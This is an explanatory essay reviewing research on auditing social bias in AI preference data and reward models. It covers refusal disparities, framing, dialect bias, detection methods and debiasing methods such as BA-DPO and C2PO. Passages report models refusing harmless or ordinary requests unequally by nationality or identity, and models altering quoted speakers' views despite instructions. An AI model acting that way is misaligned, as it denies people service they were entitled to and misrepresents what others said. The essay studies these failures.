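A refusal omits the entire answer. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, who was either American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 refused 20 of 60 times for Americans and 43 of 60 times for North Koreans. When asked what should be done in matters such as housing assistance, it refused 33 of 60 times for Americans and 58 of 60 times for North Koreans. The other two models never refused.

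The researchers then gave the refusals to seven tools that score texts for bias. A toxicity classifier flagged none of them. HurtLex, a list of hateful words, flagged all of them, but only because it includes "can", which matched the "can" in "I can't". Another word list rated the refusals as clean, so including them made the model look less biased against North Koreans. Their average bias score on that list fell from 2.16 to 1.95 times the score for Americans.

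Language models used as judges did not solve the problem either. One recognized some refusals as unequal service, but because it saw only one response at a time, it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. Kashif and colleagues conclude that no tool that judges responses one at a time can succeed, however accurate it is, because the disparity is a difference between two sets of responses. The same argument applies to token scores read one response at a time.

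The implicit token reward does at least depend on the prompt. Suppose preference training had raised Llama's refusal rate from 20% for both nationalities to the observed 33% and 72%. If all refusals began with the same word and no other answer did, the log ratio of that word would be 0.51 after prompts about Americans and 1.28 after prompts about North Koreans. Averaging the scores by nationality would reveal the disparity, but an auditor who has already sorted the prompts by nationality can simply count the refusals. (Even this requires care. Without a correction for curly apostrophes in "can't", Kashif and colleagues' search would have missed 20 refusals and put the ratio in the second experiment at 1.15 instead of 1.76.)

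Whether a refusal harms or protects a group depends on the request. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) gave language models 800 harmful requests about each of 41 groups, such as asking for an essay on why a group should not have important jobs. Among religious groups, the models refused most often when the request targeted Jews or Muslims and least often when it targeted Taoists. Of the nationalities, Mexicans were among the most protected, and Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least. Refusal rates differed significantly between groups in every case except GPT-4o's treatment of gender.

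*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a Llama model that refused to respond to the harmless statement "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." The words "I cannot" might have the same score here as in a refusal that protects Jewish people, even though here they exclude them.

The disparities also vary greatly between models. In *VISTA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time when the person in the image was Asian and 35% when the person was Black. Four of the other five models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

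### The same facts in a different tone

Rickman's summaries also differ in framing. Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man living alone "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For the woman with the identical record, it wrote "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Across all of Gemma's summaries, "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 for women, while "despite" appeared 478 times for men and 753 for women. A fair summary might well use any of these words.

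Token scores are poor at detecting framing because its effect is spread over many words. Suppose annotators prefer a confident letter about a man to a modest one by 0.8, and 40 words contribute equally to the difference. Each word accounts for only 0.02. If the error in a single token's score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error is typically several times larger than the effect, and a ranking of tokens will mostly reflect noise.

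One remedy is to add up the scores over a phrase or a passage. The sum over all 40 words is 0.8, while the standard deviation of the error grows only to about 0.63, because independent errors partly cancel. This is still too much error to detect the effect in a single letter, but averaging over 100 similar letters reduces it to 0.06, which makes the effect obvious. Summing therefore recovers an effect that individual scores miss, at least when the errors are independent. A systematic tendency to score certain positions higher would add up along with the signal.

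As the passage grows, however, the sum approaches the implicit reward of the whole response, which ordinary DPO provides without token weights. Treating a response as one unit is therefore often better for framing, although Yang and colleagues argue against this.

Adding up TI-DPO's own weights would be even less useful, because they have no sign. If they also add up to one over a response, the weights of a 40-token passage in a 100-token letter will tend to total around 0.4, whatever the passage's tone.

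The order of the words can matter too. "She is brilliant but often late" and "She is often late but brilliant" contain the same words but leave different impressions. An auditor can find the difference between the two versions' total scores, do the same with "he", and compare the two differences, as with the missing research sentence. If putting the praise last raises the total by 0.3 for both men and women, annotators just like sentences that end with praise, but if it raises the total by 0.3 for men and not at all for women, there is a bias.

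### How researchers have measured framing

Researchers who study framing have generally compared large numbers of texts. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for reference letters for two 22-year-old students. It called Kelly a "well-liked member" of the academic community, and Joseph a "natural leader" and "role model". Both letters are full of praise, but research on letters written by people suggests that employers value language about leadership and initiative, which psychologists call agentic, more than language about warmth.

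To find such differences systematically, the researchers used an odds ratio to compare how often each word appeared in letters for men and women. If "leader" accounted for 20 of every 1,000 nouns in letters for men and 5 of every 1,000 in letters for women, the ratio would be (20/980)/(5/995), or about 4.1. The researchers also measured the percentage of sentences in each letter that were formal, positive or agentic, and tested whether this differed by gender. They report significant gender bias in letters from both ChatGPT and Alpaca, a smaller open model.

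The odds ratio ranks individual words and would probably put "leader" near the top. An auditor can therefore find suspicious words by comparing groups, but can't derive the group comparison from a list of suspicious words. The calculation needs only the finished letters, so it also works for models whose weights and training data are secret.

Later studies have found similar patterns. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. In one, GPT-3.5 used more agentic terms in recommendation letters for men and more communal ones in letters for women.

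Framing can also change what somebody appears to believe. *Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) examined 10,850 news articles that seven language models had written from statements on political topics. In 33% to 38% of the quotations, the models altered a supporter's words to express the opposite view, although the instructions forbade distortion. A reader can detect this only by checking the quotation against the original statement. The altered sentence may be ordinary, and scores for its words contain no information about what the speaker said.

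### Dialect without a group name

Dialect can reveal a person's likely background without any word that names a group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested five families of language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with texts in African American Language (which they call African American English) and in standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The researchers asked the models what the speaker was like, or what the verdict should be in a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence.

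The models convicted speakers of African American Language 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. When the researchers said that the speaker had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American Language speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. These averages include tests in which the two sets of texts had different meanings, but the researchers report that tests with matched meanings gave consistent results overall.

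Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of the dialect separately, and each evoked the stereotypes, so no single token was responsible for this prejudice. Texts with a higher density of these features evoked the stereotypes more strongly. Any one word could therefore score low even if the whole text has a large effect.

Many of the relevant words are also too common to put on a list of sensitive tokens. "Be" appears in almost every long English text and signals the dialect only in certain places, such as where standard English would use "am". Two of the eight features are omissions, one of "is" or "are" and the other of the "s" in a verb such as "walks". As with the missing research sentence, a score can at best fall on whatever follows the omission.

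Preference data may not have caused this prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback. The adjectives that the models associated with African Americans when asked openly became much more favourable, rising from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The adjectives they associated with the dialect did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The two models may differ in other ways, but this suggests that the feedback improved the model's explicit statements about African Americans and left a prejudice from pretraining in place. An auditor who looked only at scores for racial terms would see the improvement but miss the remaining prejudice against the dialect.

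### Reward models and African American Language

Reward models can nevertheless add a dialect bias during preference training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs from the RewardBench leaderboard and on versions of the same pairs translated into African American Language using fixed rules. All 17 models agreed less often with the original preference labels on the translated pairs. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was significant for 12 models.

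In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. When the request was in standard English, a reward model scored a refusal above a response that gave out the number. The ranking reversed when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The researchers also kept the prompt in African American Language and compared responses in the two dialects. All 17 models scored responses in White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for standard American English, higher, with effect sizes between 0.34 and 0.85 standard deviations. This comparison is fairly reliable because both responses answer the same prompt. A language model trained with these rewards would learn to answer speakers of African American Language in a different dialect. Not everyone would object to that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot using their dialect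 less trustworthy than one using standard English.

Some of the effect may come from the translation. When other researchers tested part of the same translation method, speakers of the dialect rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model may be right to score awkward text lower. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. On these, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most of these texts came from Twitter and had no prompt, so they are unlike the text reward models usually score. But the results are mixed enough that the large effects on translated text probably overstate the bias.

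An auditor could line up the two versions of a response and add up the token scores for each phrase that differs, such as "I be" and "I am". This might show which dialect features lower the total score most, which the gap between the two totals can't show. But the breakdown would be unreliable, because the score for the first dialect feature may include part of the penalty for later ones, just as the score for "brilliant" could include part of the effect of "he". Changing one feature at a time and rescoring the whole text, much as Hofmann and colleagues did for stereotypes, avoids this problem.

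The weights from training would be even less useful, because texts in African American Language are rare in preference datasets. Mire and colleagues suggest that this scarcity partly explains the drop in accuracy. If so, the bias comes from text missing from the data, and an auditor could inspect the weight of every token in every pair without finding the cause.

Dialect can also have the opposite effect on refusals from naming a group. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 responses from two open models. Some requests stated the user's identity, for example as a Black man, and others signalled it through African American or Singaporean English. Stating a Black identity led to more refusals. Writing in dialect reduced refusals to almost zero, but the answers were more negative, particularly about politics and religion.

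The researchers used one fixed sentence for each dialect, and the African American one began with "Yo", so the models may have reacted partly to the casual tone. Still, an auditor who tested only stated identities would have concluded that the models were too cautious with Black users, and missed that users who wrote in the dialect got less filtered answers. Comparing the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair would not reveal either effect, because both responses share the user's prompt.

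## Can the bias be traced to the preference data and corrected?

Tracing a bias can mean finding the word associated with it, the preference pairs a model learned it from, or the reason annotators labeled those pairs as they did. An auditor could at best use token weights to find the word. Finding the pairs or the reason requires comparing many pairs, and even then the answer is often approximate. Correcting a bias can be easier than tracing it, but someone has to identify the bias first.

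### A bias that no single pair shows

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pairs of responses that introduce a surgeon whose gender the prompt doesn't specify. In every pair, one response says "he" and the other says "she", and the "he" responses are no better on average. Annotators choose the "he" response in 5,800 pairs, or 58%.

If they had ignored the pronoun, "he" would have won about 5,000 times, give or take 50, so 5,800 wins is overwhelming evidence that they favored it. But 58 wins in a sample of 100 pairs would be unremarkable.

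A model trained on these labels can write "he" much more than 58% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 58% preference corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.32 for "he". With β = 0.1, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak, so a model that wrote "he" half the time before training would do so 96% of the time if it fitted these labels perfectly.

Still, every pair looks ordinary. About 5,000 of the 5,800 wins for "he" would have happened anyway, so the bias accounts for only about 800 of them. An auditor who already knew about the bias, picked one of these pairs at random and attributed the win to it would be wrong about six times out of seven. A high token weight on "he" wouldn't help identify the 800, because the other 5,000 chosen responses contain the same pronoun.

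### Counting what wins

The simplest audit of a dataset is to choose an attribute, keep the pairs in which only one response has it, and count how often that response wins. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) expresses the result as log-odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. In MultiPref, a dataset labelled by 227 people, the longer response won 73% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, which gives log-odds of 0.99. This could be a bias towards length, but the longer responses may also have been better.

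They therefore built a second dataset with a known bias. They took 7,177 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and signed many of them with names that suggest a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, set up to favor women's names and names common among Black Americans, voted on the pairs. In some pairs, both responses were the same text with different signatures, so quality could not explain the choice. In those pairs, women's names won at log-odds of 0.95 and names common among Black Americans at 0.70, so simple counting was enough to detect both biases before any training.

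The counts measured the biases less well. The planted racial preference was slightly stronger on average than the gender preference (1.13 against 1.00), but a third of the annotators generally leaned the other way, and their votes partly cancelled out the others'. When the researchers also counted pairs whose texts differed in quality, the figure for gender fell from 0.95 to 0.71.

Counting can also detect an omission if the auditor knows what to count. For example, in the reference letters for Mark and Anna Lee, the auditor could count, separately for men and women, how often the letter that mentions research wins. If it wins 73% of the time for men and 50% for women, the labels reward research only in letters about men.

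### Finding preferences that nobody listed

Some newer methods try to discover what the annotators liked without starting from a prepared list. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o to suggest why a person had preferred one response in each of 18,319 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They grouped the 4,469 different reasons it gave into 230 categories and kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the pairs. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

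When 50 people saw a suggested reason alongside several alternatives, they picked it more than 70% of the time. But this method would probably miss the surgeon stereotype, because GPT-4o explained one pair at a time. "Clarity" is a plausible reason for preferring almost any introduction of a surgeon, including the 800 that won because of a pronoun. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) also uses language models to turn preference data into written principles, which people can inspect for bias.

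Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for patterns across the whole dataset before they ask a language model to describe anything. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding of the whole text and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. Then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a small number of active features. Here it learns 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair.
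2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. Another model then applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the description doesn't match it significantly better than chance.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, while holding the difference in length constant.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven widely used datasets. They measured how well the features predicted the annotators' choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672 and a trained reward model averaged 0.766, so the features achieved roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

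In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning response often contained unsafe material. In another dataset, Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to most of the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic even where it is relevant. The example also shows that a feature can predict choices without explaining them, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge.

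These features can describe omissions, which is an advantage over token weights. One feature in Community Alignment was that a response "frames things optimistically, omitting critique", and such responses had a win rate 12 points higher.

But the method averages over all the pairs in a dataset. If annotators reward research in letters about men and ignore it in letters about women, it will report a moderate preference for research. An auditor would have to add a term for the group:

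$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta z+\delta\,(z\times g)$$

Here $p$ is the first response's chance of winning, $z$ is 1 if only that response mentions research and −1 if only the other one does, and $g$ is 1 for letters about women and 0 for letters about men. The bias is δ. In the earlier example, β would be 1 and δ would be −1. Movva and colleagues estimate similar differences between annotators, but not between the people the responses describe. A dictionary of only 32 features may also lack a feature for a difference as small as a pronoun.

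### Features inside a reward model

Other researchers put the sparse autoencoder inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r=\sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the end of the response and $w_i$ is its weight. GPT-4o names each feature from texts that activate it. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features by counting how often each is active at the end of chosen and rejected responses.

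If a reward model had a feature for male doctors with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.16, the feature would add 0.32 to the reward. A developer could remove this bonus by setting the weight to zero. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of edit on safety-related features. It changed the rewards on the targeted data and had little effect on the rewards on the original data.

Features probably don't always separate this cleanly. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, left a language model unchanged and trained a small add-on to strengthen or weaken its features according to preference data. With the larger of their two models, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to zero. They suspect that some features needed to satisfy the preferences are entangled with mathematical ability.

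They also measured which features the training relied on. When they switched off the add-on's changes to features for style and formatting, the smaller model's loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12. Doing the same for features about ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. An auditor who starts with the strongest features in an ordinary preference dataset will therefore probably find formatting preferences, such as a preference for bullet points, long before social biases, such as a stereotype about surgeons.

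### Estimating the influence of one pair

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to preference pairs. The auditor first collects a validation set, a small set of pairs with labels they trust. The influence of training pair $i$ is then

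$$I_i=-\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

where $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the reward model's parameters, and $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the same gradient for the validation set. $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained model, which determines how far the parameters would move. If $I_i$ is positive, giving the pair more weight makes the model worse on the validation set.

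We can work this out for the surgeon pairs if the reward model has only one parameter, the bonus for "he". Training sets the bonus to 0.32. If "he" and "she" win equally often in the auditor's validation set, each pair in which "he" won has an influence of 0.14, and each pair in which "she" won has an influence of −0.19. The signs are right, since each win for "he" pushed the bonus up. But all 5,800 wins for "he" have the same score, so influence can't identify the 800 that the leaning caused. A real reward model also judges quality, so pairs in which a clearly worse "he" response won would have higher influence scores.

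Calculating the formula exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate the curvature and compress each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and calculating the influence scores then took about a minute and a half.

To test the method, the researchers used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped some labels to favor the longer response in one experiment and the more sycophantic one in another. A flipped pair scored higher than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for other scoring methods. At the same rate of false alarms, the method also found more flipped pairs than GPT-4o did.

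They then looked for length bias in the original labels. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Influence is therefore useful for deciding which pairs to read first, although 38 of the 100 suspicious labels were correct.

Min and colleagues did not test stereotypes, and their results depended heavily on the validation set. For length bias, they used a validation set in which the better responses were also short. As few as 50 such pairs could be enough, but when they took the pairs from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. An auditor looking for gender bias would need a validation set designed to expose it, and so would still have to suspect that bias before using influence functions.

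### Retraining without the suspect pairs

After finding suspicious pairs, a developer can remove or relabel them and retrain the model. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses a different approximation of influence to filter noisy pairs from a dataset of summaries. It reports that retraining on the filtered data raised accuracy by a modest 1.5%.

Movva and colleagues got a much larger effect by relabelling. They took the Chatbot Arena pairs in which the feature for refusals was strongest and flipped up to 1,000 labels so that the refusal was preferred. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities hardly changed. But these labels were easy to judge individually, since one response refused a harmful request and the other fulfilled it, and the surgeon pairs offer no such sign of which label is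 wrong.

A developer can correct the surgeon data without knowing which 800 labels the leaning changed. Deleting 1,600 of the 5,800 wins for "he" at random would leave 4,200 wins for each pronoun. Giving each win for "he" a weight of 0.72 would have the same effect without discarding any data. Deleting all 5,800 would leave only wins for "she" and teach the opposite bias.

This works because we assumed that the "he" responses were no better on average. If they were better written, balancing the pronouns would also penalize good writing. The developer could check by swapping the pronouns in a sample of pairs and asking annotators to judge them again.

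### What made the annotators choose?

Even the right list of pairs doesn't explain why people labelled them as they did. If 100 annotators each label the same number of pairs, "he" could win 58% of the time because every annotator leans slightly towards it, or because 16 of them always choose it and the other 84 have no preference. The first case might call for new instructions, and the second for new annotators.

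To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs to know which annotator made each judgment. Ferrara and colleagues estimated a separate bias for each of sixty simulated annotators, using about 400 judgments from each. The estimates correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. But the researchers know of no public dataset that identifies its annotators and includes responses with gender- or race-coded markers, so outsiders can't yet test the method on real annotators' prejudice.

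Collecting more data also can't reveal how biased annotators are on average. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels show only how biased annotators are relative to one another. If every annotator prefers "he" by 0.32, the labels are equally consistent with a shared bias and with "he" making a response better by 0.32. We call the preference a bias because we think the pronoun shouldn't matter, a moral judgment that no method can extract from the labels. A small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased would also settle the question, but it's unclear whether anyone could find such people.

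The cause may also lie in how the responses were produced, because annotators can only express preferences about features that vary between responses, whatever their instructions. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which sampled responses from 21 language models, the responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether they answered at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content.

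A developer could test the instructions by giving two randomly selected groups of annotators different guidelines for the same pairs. If a language model provided the labels, the developer could have another model relabel a sample, though both models might share a stereotype.

Annotators' working conditions are another possible cause. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a framework for auditing "rater state", which includes an annotator's mood and attention while labelling. They suggest that annotators who spend long periods with distressing material may begin to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not remove the shift.

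The framework has not been tested on data. It consists of a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, which would compare three versions of an open model on 200 prompts. The pilot would check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable and whether they differ between types of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it could not show that the annotators' state caused any difference. Researchers would need companies' records of who labelled what and when, or a controlled experiment, to show this.

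The framework is about emotional support rather than stereotypes, but the same records could help explain the surgeon labels. If annotators saw similar pairs throughout a shift but chose "he" 54% of the time at the start and 62% at the end, tiredness would be a plausible cause that token weights could not reveal.

### When other words carry the stereotype

Yang and colleagues write that identifying the biased tokens offers a direct way to mitigate the bias. But if those tokens are given lower weights or left out of the loss, the same response is still labelled as preferred, so training will push harder on the remaining words.

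Suppose every "he" response in the 10,000 pairs also contains "brilliant", every "she" response contains "gentle", and annotators care only about the pronoun. As in an earlier example, the reference model uses the two adjectives equally often, and follows "brilliant" with "he" 95% of the time and "gentle" with "he" 30% of the time, so it writes "he" in 62.5% of its introductions.

A developer now sets the weight of both pronouns to zero and trains with β = 0.1. The loss can fall only if the model changes its adjectives. When the model fits the labels perfectly, it writes "brilliant" 96% of the time. Even if the pronoun probabilities after each adjective stay the same, "he" now appears in 92.5% of introductions, so the model has become far more biased despite the pronouns being removed from the loss.

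Ferrara and colleagues observed something similar in their dataset of signed responses. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 50% to 96% and that of a Black-coded name from 52% to 99%. When their method corrected for both preferences, the probabilities were 55% and 61%. When it corrected only for gender, Black-coded names stayed at 99% and women's names fell only to 84%. The model had learned to favour the names of Black women, so leaving the racial preference uncorrected also preserved much of the gender preference.

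Correcting one bias can also strengthen a quite different one. In MultiPref, annotators tended to prefer long answers and answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. Ferrara and colleagues tested an existing method that penalizes length. At its published strength, answers shrank from 385 tokens to 138, but the length-adjusted share with Markdown rose from 62% to 70%. They interpret this as pressure shifting from length to formatting.

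These are only two examples, and neither uses token weights. But they make it unlikely that suppressing a flagged word would be enough, especially when many other words are associated with the same group. The attribution penalties discussed earlier had a related problem. They reduced some disparities while others grew.

### Training that allows for the bias

Ferrara and colleagues' own method, BA-DPO, leaves all the words in the loss and adds one number for the annotators' bias. Let $u$ be the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response, as in ordinary DPO. The new loss is

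$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta\,(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)$$

where $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ are 1 if the chosen or rejected response has the attribute, here "he", and 0 otherwise. Training learns θ together with the language model. In the surgeon example, θ can become 0.32 and explain why "he" wins 58% of the time, so the model itself doesn't need to change its pronouns.

The method corrects the bias by changing how much each pair affects training. Once θ is 0.32, each win for "he" has a weight of 0.42 and each win for "she" has a weight of 0.58, so the 5,800 wins for "he" and the 4,200 wins for "she" balance exactly. Differences in quality still affect training because they don't depend on the pronoun.

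On the signed responses, BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift that DPO had caused in the two main models, with no loss of quality as measured by a separate reward model. On MultiPref, which has real annotators, it removed about half the extra length. These results are encouraging, but the simulated annotators voted according to the same formula that BA-DPO assumes, and real prejudice may be less regular. By default, BA-DPO keeps any bias that the reference model had before preference training.

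In another experiment, Ferrara and colleagues corrected a model after DPO had biased it, without using the preference data. They had the model answer new prompts, replaced the names in the signatures to create pairs that differed only in gender or race, and trained it on each pair in both orders with a fixed correction. The probability of a woman's name fell from 96% to 50%, and that of a Black-coded name fell from 99% to 47%.

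The generated text changed less than the model's probabilities did. In one run, 69% of the signatures still had a Black woman's name. The researchers explain that many Black-coded names share a first token, such as "La", while white-coded names mostly start with different tokens from one another. The usual sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, so they favour the shared first tokens. Developers should therefore check the generated text as well as the probabilities.

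*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) creates new preference pairs in which the stereotype is the main difference. GPT-4o writes a well-reasoned answer to a question, then rewrites the reasoning so that it relies on a stereotype, for example by assuming that a doctor is a man. Training uses $m$, the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, multiplied by a constant. The ordinary preference loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, has less effect as the model learns to prefer the good answer. *C2PO* adds a penalty, $\max(0,\delta-m)^2$, which keeps training the model to increase $m$ until it reaches a chosen margin $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$ and $m = 0.6$, the penalty is 0.16.

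On BBQ, which tests whether models rely on stereotypes when answering questions, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters had a bias score of 3.6 and an accuracy of 97.5% with C2PO, compared with 5.6 and 50.4% with DPO. However, some of the training pairs came from BBQ. None came from WinoBias, which tests whether models link pronouns to stereotypical occupations, and accuracy there was close to 50% with every method. So the training did not help with the kind of stereotype in the surgeon example.

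In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) train a small reward model to recognize social bias. Three language models took turns labelling the most and least biased sentence in sets of four. The language model in training then writes four answers to each prompt, and training favours the ones that score better than the group's average. This reduced bias more than DPO or PPO (an older reinforcement learning method) on all three benchmarks. They tested only one model, Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters. The approach also replaces the human annotators' stereotypes with whatever stereotypes the labelling models have.

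None of these methods requires identifying which token is responsible. BA-DPO adds its correction to the comparison of whole responses, C2PO averages over all the tokens in an answer, and BiasGRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Like Yang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues criticize DPO for treating a response as a single unit, but their own method succeeds largely by choosing better units to compare.

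### Planting a stereotype

The claim about TI-DPO would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could take the 10,000 pairs of surgeons' introductions, start with labels based only on quality, so that each pronoun wins 5,000 times, and flip 800 labels from "she" to "he". The result would look just like the biased dataset above, but the researcher would know which 800 pairs were changed. The researcher could then train on it with TI-DPO and use each method to select the 800 most suspicious pairs.

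Choosing pairs at random would find about 64 of the planted pairs. Counting would show that "he" wins too often, and choosing at random among the 5,800 wins for "he" would find about 110 planted pairs. Token weights have to find more than 110 to be more useful than counting. The comparison should also include random token weights, weights based only on position, and influence scores calculated with a small balanced validation set.

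Planted pairs would probably be hard to find using TI-DPO's weights, because the weights don't depend directly on the label. Influence scores have a better chance of finding them, because the worse response in a planted pair is labeled as preferred.

A second version would plant an omission. It would use 10,000 pairs of reference letters for surgeons, half of them about women, in which only one letter mentions the surgeon's research. Annotators prefer that letter 73% of the time. In the pairs about women, 800 labels would then be flipped so that the letter without research wins. That letter would now win in 2,150 of the pairs about women, and 800 of those picked at random would include about 300 with flipped labels. An auditor could find that many by counting, but only after thinking to count mentions of research separately for men and women. The winning letters would contain no suspicious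 word for a token weight to mark.

Each method should be run once with the bias named in advance and once without, because Yang and colleagues claim that the weights make a bias explicit. Running the methods on a dataset with no planted bias would show whether they report biases that aren't there. Finally, the 800 pairs that each method selected would be removed or relabeled and the model retrained, to check whether it still tends to write about male surgeons.

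No published study appears to have run this comparison. Ferrara and colleagues planted a social bias in preference data and showed that simple counts reveal it, but they didn't test whether token weights would. Min and colleagues compared influence scores with other detectors, but for length and sycophancy rather than social bias. Researchers who planted words to test attribution methods used classifiers rather than preference training. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since each training run on Ferrara and colleagues' smallest model took 70 to 150 minutes on a single GPU.
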